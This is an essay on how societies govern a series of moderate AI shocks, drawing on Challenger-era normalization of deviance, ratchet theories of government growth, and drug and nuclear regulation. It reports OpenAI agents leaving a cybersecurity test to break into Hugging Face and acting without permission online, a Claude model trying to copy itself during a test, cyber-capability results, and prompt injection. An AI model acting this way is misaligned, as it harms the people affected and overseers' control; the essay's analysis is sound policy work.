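# Governing repeated moderate AI shocks: erosion of vigilance, growth of oversight, and preparedness between shocks

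## Repeated AI shocks and the single break that many expected

An AI shock is an event that abruptly changes what large numbers of people believe about the power or danger of artificial intelligence (AI). It doesn't have to do any harm, so the release of a chatbot can be a shock, as can a break-in. A shock is moderate if society absorbs it without lasting damage to its ability to respond. Since late 2022, moderate shocks have kept arriving, separated by calmer periods, while AI's underlying capability has kept growing. This pattern is a staircase of shocks. Governing it means keeping laws, agencies and company safeguards in working order during the calm periods, when few people are thinking about them.

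Much early writing on AI risk was about preparing for a single discontinuity rather than repeated shocks. A discontinuity here means an abrupt jump in AI capability or harm, with little warning and perhaps no second chance.

### Two pictures of how the danger arrives

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two causal routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive route, the catastrophe comes through an abrupt, large-scale event. In the usual story, a system far more capable than any human pursues a goal that nobody quite intended. It acquires computers, money and infrastructure because these help with almost any goal, and each acquisition makes it harder to stop. Kasirzadeh finds the same assumption in the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes an existential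 catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". If that is right, only the rules and controls already in force when the event happens will matter, so governance has to be complete beforehand.

People who hold this view tend to doubt that there will be a useful warning shot, meaning a shock that people take as evidence of a larger danger ahead. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 essay from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." It argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, and that accidents with weaker systems will lead people to draw the wrong lesson.

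A newer argument for a sudden break concerns AI systems that do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, which then do more research. Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, and progress fades. At exactly 1 progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. The estimates the paper cites, drawn from the history of three subfields, have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Something else may well get in the way. If testing new ideas takes ever more computing power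 as models grow, the limited data suggest that no explosion of this kind can happen. Chan and colleagues, some of whom hold senior positions at OpenAI and Anthropic, still conclude that normal policymaking could not keep up with such an acceleration, and that governments must therefore prepare in advance.

In Kasirzadeh's other route, the accumulative one, smaller disruptions build up and interact, each leaving society a little less resilient, until a further event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, lost jobs and eroded rights have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. A healthier world might have coped. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that they were far less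 tightly connected than the present one. This is a fair point about how quickly trouble spreads, but it doesn't by itself show that the collapse would be permanent.

For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. She also recommends a network of bodies for accumulative risk, which would monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators track strain across a banking system.

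A staircase of shocks resembles the accumulative route, with one difference. On Kasirzadeh's path the disruptions weaken society. Moderate shocks, by definition, leave its ability to respond intact, and a country could even come out of one better prepared, with a new law and inspectors who know their work. It could also come out of it bored. In that case the shock was never moderate, because it damaged the ability to respond in a way that nobody would have noticed at the time. So a society on a staircase gets several chances to respond and several chances to get used to danger, and a good deal turns on which effect is larger. (Nor does a staircase rule out a cliff at the top. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe could start after any number of survivable steps.)

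### Why steady progress can arrive in steps

Fairly smooth improvement in AI can still produce shocks, partly because small gains in reliability compound over long tasks. An intruder in a computer network has to get through a long chain of steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. Suppose the chain has 32 steps and a model gets through each with probability p, with no second tries. It then completes the chain with probability p^32, which is about one in 180 when p is 0.85, one in five when p is 0.95, and nearly three in four when p is 0.99. Real agents can back up and try again, so the formula simplifies heavily, but anyone who counts only completed break-ins will see almost none for a long time and then a great many.

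The figure of 32 comes from a real test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to complete. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

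Results rose much more sharply on the institute's next hard test, Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network with stronger defences and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

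*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges graded by difficulty. Success rates rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top "elite" class. This improvement is large enough that it would be wrong to call the Zero Energy result an artefact of scoring, but it is well short of a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. The pass-or-fail result also hides improvement after the threshold was passed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra look the same on it, but Constantin reports that the median successful run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 to 15.4 hours and $168.

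The test conditions limit what the results show about attacks on real companies. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A failing score deserves equal caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy, was one of the models behind an attack on a real company in July 2026, alongside a more capable unreleased model.

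Company rules also create thresholds, so a model's label can change suddenly even though the evidence behind it builds up gradually. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, the company said it could not rule out this level of capability.

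Shocks are also abrupt because the public learns of a capability all at once, after it already exists. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model that had finished training months earlier, and it had sold access to similar text generators since 2020, so the capability was mostly there before the release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later models months ahead. The Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November, more than two weeks before the institute published them. Jumps in capability are not necessarily planned, either. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute regards skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

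British officials have described advances in AI as a "step change" more than once. A government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, credits Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 with a "step-change" in cyber capabilities. The Zero Energy result then prompted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two step changes in one year look more like a series of shocks than a single break.

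### The main shocks, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that let anyone converse with a large language model, a system trained to predict text. By a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users about two months later.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American reasoning systems, apparently at much lower cost. The chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a single day.
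- November 2025: Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The AI did most of the hands-on work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI Security Institute judged able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.
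- July 2026: OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at roughly 1,200, while Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, writes of thousands, hundreds of which joined the attack.
- September 2026, the warnings: Jacob Coxon, a researcher four months into a job at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed, publicly put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%.
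- September 2026, the incidents: OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens more cases of its agents acting without permission on the internet, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. On 20 September it happened again, and OpenAI paused training for the second time in under three months.

So far, these incidents mostly count as moderate. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since an intelligence alliance's warning in June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. OpenAI's agents harmed the people concerned when they leaked private images, but the harm was far smaller in scale than Kasirzadeh's blackout.

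Whether these incidents count as warning shots is more contested, because it depends on how people interpret them. After the July attack, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it "a quintessential warning shot", in remarks collected by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the talk of rogue machines, arguing that observers were mistaking a faulty reward for autonomy on a task that people had directed the models to do. A society will fix its test environments if it accepts Khlaaf's description and want a regulator if it accepts Bearman's.

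The gaps between the entries have also shrunk, from 26 months to ten, five, three and then two. Some of this is due to selection, since recent incidents are easier to recall and a longer list would include more from 2023 and 2024. But if the trend is real, governments have less time to prepare between shocks.

### What a shock can open

A shock can create a policy window, a short period in which a major policy change becomes possible. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three largely independent streams and held that a window opens when they line up. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as needing government action. In the solution stream, specialists work out possible remedies. The politics stream consists of the public mood and the calculations of those in office. The climate-policy paper *Planning to fail?* explains that,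 for officeholders, the benefit of acting has to outweigh the risk.

*Why Was the Policy Idea on the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel Gazetted in Kenya?*, a case study, says that problems become visible through indicators, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events such as crises and disasters. The Hugging Face attack was a focusing event, and Zero Energy scores are an indicator. For either to lead to legislation, someone has to connect the streams in Kingdon's framework, and he called that person a policy entrepreneur. *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C*, which applies the framework to a neglected disease, warns that without such a person the opportunity will probably pass.

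In the summer of 2026, Washington had a problem, the July attack, and some remedies had already been proposed. Representative Ted Lieu had a proposal for an AI "kill switch", which he renewed in September, and policy advocates wanted the government to see what companies were building before release. But the administration and much of Congress were hostile to regulation. Then Coxon resigned, and within about a day and a half even Senator Ted Cruz, a loud advocate of beating China in the AI race, was saying that guardrails were needed, as Axios reported. Two streams can also line up without a shock. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of national AI strategies in the Gulf, finds that Qatar's problem and policy streams are connected but its politics are too weak to produce a comprehensive legal framework.

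If AI causes a single sudden break, the policy window in Kingdon's model may open too late to be of use, so the remedy must already be law. With repeated shocks, it is enough at first to have a remedy drafted when the next one arrives. But the model mainly explains how an issue gets onto the agenda. It explains much less about what happens the fifth time a window opens, or what happens to a law two years after the window closes.

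Repeated moderate shocks therefore raise three questions. Does the response weaken with each shock that people survive? Do any new laws, staff, funding or enforcement last after attention moves on? And can the response be designed so that the right people act at the next shock even if hardly anyone else is paying attention?

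## The view that vigilance erodes with each shock survived

Some people expect society to respond more weakly to each AI shock than to the one before. They worry that whenever an alarming incident ends without disaster, people find the next one easier to accept, and eventually they accept one they should have stopped. The best-documented example of this pattern comes from spaceflight.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

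The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Engineers had been finding damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals meant to contain hot gas in the joints, since the shuttle's second flight in 1981.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade studying the Challenger launch and called what she found the normalization of deviance. When something departs from what an organisation expected and nothing terrible follows, people there come to regard the departure as normal. Vaughan had been looking for misconduct, but in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) she recalls discovering that the apparent rule violations fully complied with NASA's rules. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that cleared the O-rings to fly.

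Vaughan found the same five steps in launch after launch. Damage turned up, officials acknowledged a possible danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials declared the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging later damage.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and its contractor came to accept increasing damage to the shuttle's O-rings. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. After the second flight, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, but nobody raised this at the readiness reviews for the third. When more damage appeared in February 1984, the contractor calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA kept flying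 on a margin of about 5%. A later model predicted a maximum of 0.070 inches, but erosion reached 0.171 inches on a flight in April 1985. Managers then placed a formal constraint on further launches and waived it six times in a row.

Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review, though to the commission the waivers looked like a way of ignoring the constraint. The people involved believed they were being careful, and the way the evidence reached them made this easy to believe. A damaged flight would be followed by a fix and then several clean flights. Some damage had a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine. Day-long arguments among engineers had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review. The word "catastrophe" had lost its force because it was an official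 category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, since surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison because nobody at NASA thought they were gambling. Feynman and Vaughan agree that NASA treated safe returns as evidence of safety, but they disagree about what the engineers were thinking. If Vaughan is right, an organisation can make this mistake without having any reckless people, so getting rid of such people isn't enough to protect it.

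The Challenger disaster did not make NASA permanently more careful. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA hired more safety staff after Challenger and then cut them again. Budget pressure drove the cuts, and the run of successful missions made them look reasonable.

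### From the shuttle to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI products. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. No vendor can promise that a language model will always resist this. Rehberger argues that companies nevertheless let models take consequential actions, and gradually drop human oversight, because nothing went wrong last time. In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorses the argument and wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes enough harm to make headlines.

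AI companies are worse placed than NASA was to judge their risk from past events. Unlike the hot gas in NASA's boosters, attackers look for the weakest point, so a quiet period may only mean that nobody competent has tried yet. NASA also recovered most of its boosters and could measure the damage, while a company that stops reviewing what its AI does gives up one way of noticing near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

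This view is harder to extend from companies to society as a whole. Vaughan's engineers shared a profession, an employer and a schedule, and they had a formal procedure that turned each accepted risk into a precedent. The public has no comparable ties or procedure. It also includes many outsiders, and outsiders were astonished to read the words "acceptable risk" in NASA's charts.

There is some anecdotal evidence of dulled reactions to AI shocks. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, a few people who follow AI safety closely said online that they had barely reacted, or that everyone would soon be tired of warning shots. One explained that the attack had been easy to see coming. An event that someone already expected gives them little reason to change their mind, so a muted reaction to it isn't quite the same as getting used to danger. The same person was also emailing journalists about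 the attack, so barely reacting hadn't stopped them from acting.

Other people dismissed the attack for reasons unrelated to repetition. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects replies from readers who called it a marketing stunt or said that software without intentions is nothing to worry about. Someone who thinks the attack was a stunt has not grown used to danger, and might have said the same about the first incident. Platformer also points out that earlier alarms, such as a Claude model trying to copy itself to safety in 2025, came from controlled tests. The July attack was the first publicly known case of AI agents devising and carrying out such an attack on their own, so it does not fit well as an example of a repeated shock.

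### Three ways that survival can lower concern

Surviving a shock can make people less worried through at least three mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Emotional habituation is the most familiar way that vigilance erodes. A person feels less fear or urgency with each repetition of a similar event. Because this happens within individuals, an organisation can partly counter it by bringing in new people, who will still jump the first time they hear the alarm.

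New people help less against a shifting sense of what is normal. Someone can be as alert as ever and still judge this month's incident against last month's, when they should judge it against what everyone would have tolerated five years ago. Vaughan describes newcomers who object to a practice, learn that "this is the way we do it here", and go along with it. A better defence is to write down what counts as unacceptable before the first incident, and to keep using that document.

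The third mechanism is inference from survival, in which people treat each harmless outcome as evidence that the risk is low. A calm newcomer unaffected by the office culture could make the same inference from the data alone. This mechanism is also the hardest of the three to argue against, because the inference is sometimes correct.

### What ten harmless incidents can show

Suppose an observer wants to estimate p, the chance that any one AI incident turns catastrophic. The observer's uncertainty about p can be represented by a curve showing how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Statisticians often use the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), for this curve. Its height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). The starting values of a and b represent what the observer believed beforehand. Each catastrophic incident then adds 1 to a, and each harmless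 one adds 1 to b.

An observer who starts at Beta(1, 9) puts the average chance of catastrophe at 10%. After ten harmless incidents, the belief is Beta(1, 19) and the average is 5%. This drop in concern is justified, provided that p is the same for every incident.

How far concern should fall depends on how much evidence the original estimate rested on. Somebody who starts at Beta(10, 90) also begins at 10%, but the same ten incidents lower their estimate only to about 9%. Under the first observer's new belief, which averages 5% per incident, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of the next ten incidents will be catastrophic. If incidents are also becoming more frequent, the danger per year can rise while the danger per incident falls. One incident every two months at 5% carries more risk per year than one every ten months at 10%.

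The calculation becomes misleading if AI capability grows between incidents and makes each one more dangerous than the last. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 2% for the first incident and rises by a quarter of its value with each new one. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The first ten incidents then have about an even chance of all ending without catastrophe. If they do, the observer will put the risk of the eleventh at 5%, when the true risk is almost 19%. The error comes from giving incidents with old, weak systems as much weight as incidents with new ones.

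NASA's conditions changed too. Challenger lifted off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, although the contractor's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F. The commission found O-ring damage on only three of the twenty flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or more, but on all four flights at 63°F or less. The night before the launch, managers had compared only the flights with damage, and the pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included.

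A short run of successes can't establish that a risk is tiny, either. Feynman reports that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, and its working engineers at about 1 in 100. The shuttle program had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger was lost. If the engineers were right, 24 straight successes had a 79% chance of happening, so they gave almost no support to management's estimate.

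Feynman also objected to counting safe returns at all when the rings themselves contained better evidence. Officials noted that erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't meant to crack. An observer who counts the Hugging Face attack as one more harmless incident makes a similar mistake, because OpenAI never meant its agents to leave their test.

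### When less worry is the right response

The best reply to this view is that people may worry less because they have learned something. Feynman's own report contains an example. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second, after engineers had studied the faults and fixed many of them. That decline was good evidence for worrying less about the engines.

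Some early alarms about AI were exaggerated. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 text generator for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the journalist Karl Bode argues that the press's obsession with doomsday distracts from a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function. Readers who are persuaded by Bode will react less to the next AI shock, but calling them complacent would be odd. Defences have also improved, judging by the containment of the July attack and the record pace of security fixes since.

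NASA's engineers also thought they were learning. They explained the damage and made changes, and cleaner flights sometimes followed. But their model allowed at most 0.070 inches of erosion, so when they found 0.171 inches, they had strong evidence that they didn't understand the joint. They blamed a leak-testing procedure and carried on. Lower concern is justified when somebody can explain what made the hazard smaller and later incidents stay within the limits that explanation implies. AI has a mixed record on this test. The fixes are a real reason to think some attacks have become harder, but the AI Security Institute expected its Zero Energy network to hold out much longer than it did.

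If vigilance is eroding, each shock should get a weaker response than an earlier one of equal size. The shocks must be equal in size because increasingly large shocks could draw stronger responses even from a public that was becoming harder to alarm. This makes the prediction difficult to check, since there is no agreed way to measure a shock's size.

Even so, the events of September 2026 fit the prediction badly. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic harmed nobody, and it came two months after a real break-in. If people had been growing numb, it should have drawn little notice, but *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI fears as spreading rapidly. OpenAI also paused training again that month, whereas NASA's managers never grounded the shuttle over its O-rings. A defender of the erosion view could answer that two months is too short for people to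 grow numb, and that NASA's managers took years to do so.

A weaker response to a later shock wouldn't by itself show that vigilance had eroded, because it could also reflect justified learning or political positions that the first shock had already fixed. Experiments and field studies of near misses are better at separating these explanations, because researchers can compare people who face the same risk but have different histories of surviving it.

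## The view that oversight ratchets upward

Other people expect each AI shock to leave more oversight in place than before. They focus less on public alarm than on the laws in force and the regulator's staff. The public may well lose interest a few months after an incident, but by then a legislature may have created an agency whose inspectors will keep working. This process is a ratchet if each shock raises oversight and the later retreat is only partial. The idea comes from research on why governments grow, and its best evidence comes from outside computing.

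### Why British spending stayed high after the wars

Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, found that British government spending rose from 9% of gross national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. Spending stayed on a plateau, rose sharply to a peak in wartime, and then fell to a plateau higher than the previous one.

Peacock and Wiseman explain this by separating people's views about what the government should provide from their views about how much tax they will tolerate. In settled times, people's tolerance for tax limits spending, so it can't grow much faster than the economy. In a war, people accept taxes they would once have thought intolerable, and they keep accepting them afterwards. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect and compared it to saddling a horse, where the hard part is getting the saddle on. They also described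 an inspection effect, in which a crisis shows people problems they had overlooked. For instance, wartime bombing forced the British state to take over from voluntary hospitals, which led to the National Health Service.

Spending still rose in steps when Peacock and Wiseman removed war-related costs, such as pensions and interest on debt, and then peacetime defence as well, so these costs alone do not explain the higher plateaus. They did not think a lasting rise was inevitable. The wars explain when spending jumped better than they explain how much it grew overall, because British spending was growing so fast just before 1914 that the same pace, kept up until 1955, would have given the state a similar share of the economy anyway.

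### Higgs's five stages

The economist Robert Higgs built a similar theory for the United States in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Leviathan being Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. Higgs was interested in the scope and power of government as well as its spending. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, sets out the ratchet in five stages:

1. **Normality before the crisis.** Government grows slowly, because almost every important proposal has opponents strong enough to block or weaken it. Its supporters keep refining it and wait.
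2. **Expansion.** Frightened people demand that the government do something, usually without knowing what. Officials reach for plans they already had, for plans that interest groups had ready, and for some hasty new ones.
3. **Maturity.** The new programmes settle in, their managers defend their budgets, and the public adjusts.
4. **Retrenchment.** The danger passes, people tire of the burdens, and the government gives up some of its new powers.
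5. **Normality after the crisis.** Government resumes its slow growth from a higher level.

Higgs counts government as "higher" after a crisis only if it ends up larger than it was before the crisis and larger than it would have been by then had its earlier growth continued.

The retreat is only partial because, by the fourth stage, a new agency has officials, legislators who oversee it and businesses that benefit from it, and all of them will look for reasons to keep it. If its original purpose has gone, they may find it another. For example, the US government created the Emergency Fleet Corporation to build merchant ships during the First World War, and after the war the agency turned itself into a state-owned shipping line.

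Trained staff spread the change further than any agency can. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes a historian's remark that wartime service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power", along with contacts and beliefs that they took back to their law offices and classrooms. Firms that have paid to comply may also come to defend a rule they once opposed, because repeal wouldn't refund what they spent on a testing department and would let new competitors avoid that expense. Precedents may last longest, and Higgs ranks court decisions above statutes, agencies, policies and appointments as prizes to be won in a crisis.

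Higgs thinks the ratchet works only where most people see government as the natural rescuer. In the depression of the 1890s, most Americans did not see it that way, and the federal government showed no interest in work relief or in fixing farm prices (Lanke 2014, *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*). This condition matters for AI because the American administration and much of Congress were still hostile to regulating it in the summer of 2026.

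Higgs's diagram shows a single crisis, but AI shocks have come in a series. Hall (2025) describes how she and Christopher Coyne extended the model to "compounded" crises in *The Nuclear Ratchet*, applying it to the American nuclear arsenal, which grew through the Second World War and the Cold War and later shrank. If a second shock arrives before the retreat from the first is complete, the next expansion starts from a higher level. Recent AI shocks have been only two months apart, so the retreat may barely have time to begin.

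### Three American drug laws

Reformers introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills in Congress between 1879 and 1906, according to *Part I* of the US Food and Drug Administration's account of its own history. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, with its nauseating description of the meat-packing industry, provided the final push. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on 30 June 1906.

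The Act let companies sell drugs without testing whether they were safe. By the 1930s the FDA had assembled an exhibition of legal products that included a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Even so, the FDA's *Part II* records that a bill to replace the Act stalled in Congress for five years.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which patients had been taking safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and shipped it around the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

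Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went out to find the rest, and Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, describes them working through sales slips. One inspector found a bottle on a patient's grave. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that this saved up to 4,000 lives. The FDA's legal ground for seizing the product was that it was mislabelled, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

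Congress now passed the stalled bill, and Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The deaths had also led Congress to add a section requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. This requirement was weaker than it sounds, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA stepped in.

In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Oldham Kelsey, the FDA official handling the application, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more, according to Global Health NOW. Merrell withdrew its application after reports that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The 1938 Act had allowed Kelsey to hold the drug back on safety grounds. Few Americans were probably still thinking about the antifreeze poisonings that led to the Act,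 but the FDA still had the power Congress had created 22 years earlier and an official trained to use it.

Congress changed the law again in 1962, and again a bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry and proposed tighter control and lower prices, but the Senate wouldn't support his bill. *Orphans in the Market* explains that the thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass a heavily revised version, without most of the measures to increase price competition. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and patients in trials had to give informed consent. The FDA had to approve each drug before it went on sale, whereas previously a drug could be sold if the agency didn't object. According to the FDA's *Part III*, the agency also had to assess whether every drug introduced since 1938 worked.

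In all three cases the disaster or scandal helped pass a law that had already been proposed, much as Higgs's second stage predicts. The earlier drafts also shaped what the laws required. Thalidomide was unsafe, yet the best-known requirement of the 1962 law is proof that a drug works. Congress also retreated at times. In 1976, after a public backlash, it barred the FDA from controlling the potency of dietary supplements. But companies still have to prove that a new drug is safe before they sell it.

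### From Three Mile Island to Chernobyl

In the nuclear industry, the operating companies built much of the new oversight themselves. On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by equipment failures and operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people fled. (It didn't help that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.)

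The federal regulator tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the companies also set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO wrote operating standards, inspected its members' plants in detail and tracked each one's performance, so that poor performers faced pressure from their peers. The companies had a strong motive to do this because public support for nuclear power had split, utilities were about to cancel many planned reactors, and one careless operator could bring down the rest.

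Other countries studied the accident but signed no new treaties, since the harm had stayed inside the United States. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. Governments agreed two treaties within months, and nuclear operators later formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled on INPO. WANO's members inspect one another's plants and share performance data, as INPO's had done since soon after Three Mile Island.

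The first accident therefore produced a working institution that operators could copy after the second. Such institutions can spread without legislation, but they depend on companies continuing to believe that an accident at one plant endangers them all. AI companies have some reason to believe the same about their own industry, though they might also see a rival's accident as a chance to win customers.

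### Whether to be glad of it

People who accept that oversight ratchets upward can still disagree about whether this is good. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, calls the history of American drug development one of "continued progress punctuated by transformative events", and counts the 1962 law among those events. Ballentine credits the 1938 Act with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster like those in Germany and England. On this view, safety rules come from accidents, and it is sensible to use every accident to improve them.

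Higgs describes much the same mechanism and finds it alarming. On the last page of his book, which Lanke quotes, he predicts that in future crises governments "almost certainly will gain new powers over economic and social affairs", and calls this deeply disheartening for anyone who values liberty. He gives the example of a clause that Congress included in a fifty-page army bill in 1916, allowing the president to seize transport systems in wartime. Sixteen months later, the government used it to take over the railways.

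Higgs also recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s thought of military conscription much the way they thought of being hit by a drunk driver, as one of the bad things that sometimes happen. This is the same shift in what seems normal that Diane Vaughan found at NASA, except that these men had got used to the government's response to a danger rather than to the danger itself.

Rules that fit badly can last as long as good ones. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that tied drug development to animal testing. Thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the tests adopted in response to it could have missed the danger. It does cause them in rabbits, so the choice of animal was at least part of the problem. Similarly, if a legislature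 reacted to the Hugging Face attack with detailed rules for sealing off test environments, those rules might still be in force long after the main danger had moved elsewhere.

### Sequences chosen because they ratcheted

A sceptic can reply that drug law and nuclear safety became famous examples because oversight in those fields ratcheted upward. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now commonly accept that new regulation follows tragedy. But anyone who searches the history behind a law will usually find a disaster. A fair test would start with a set of disasters and check how often new regulation followed.

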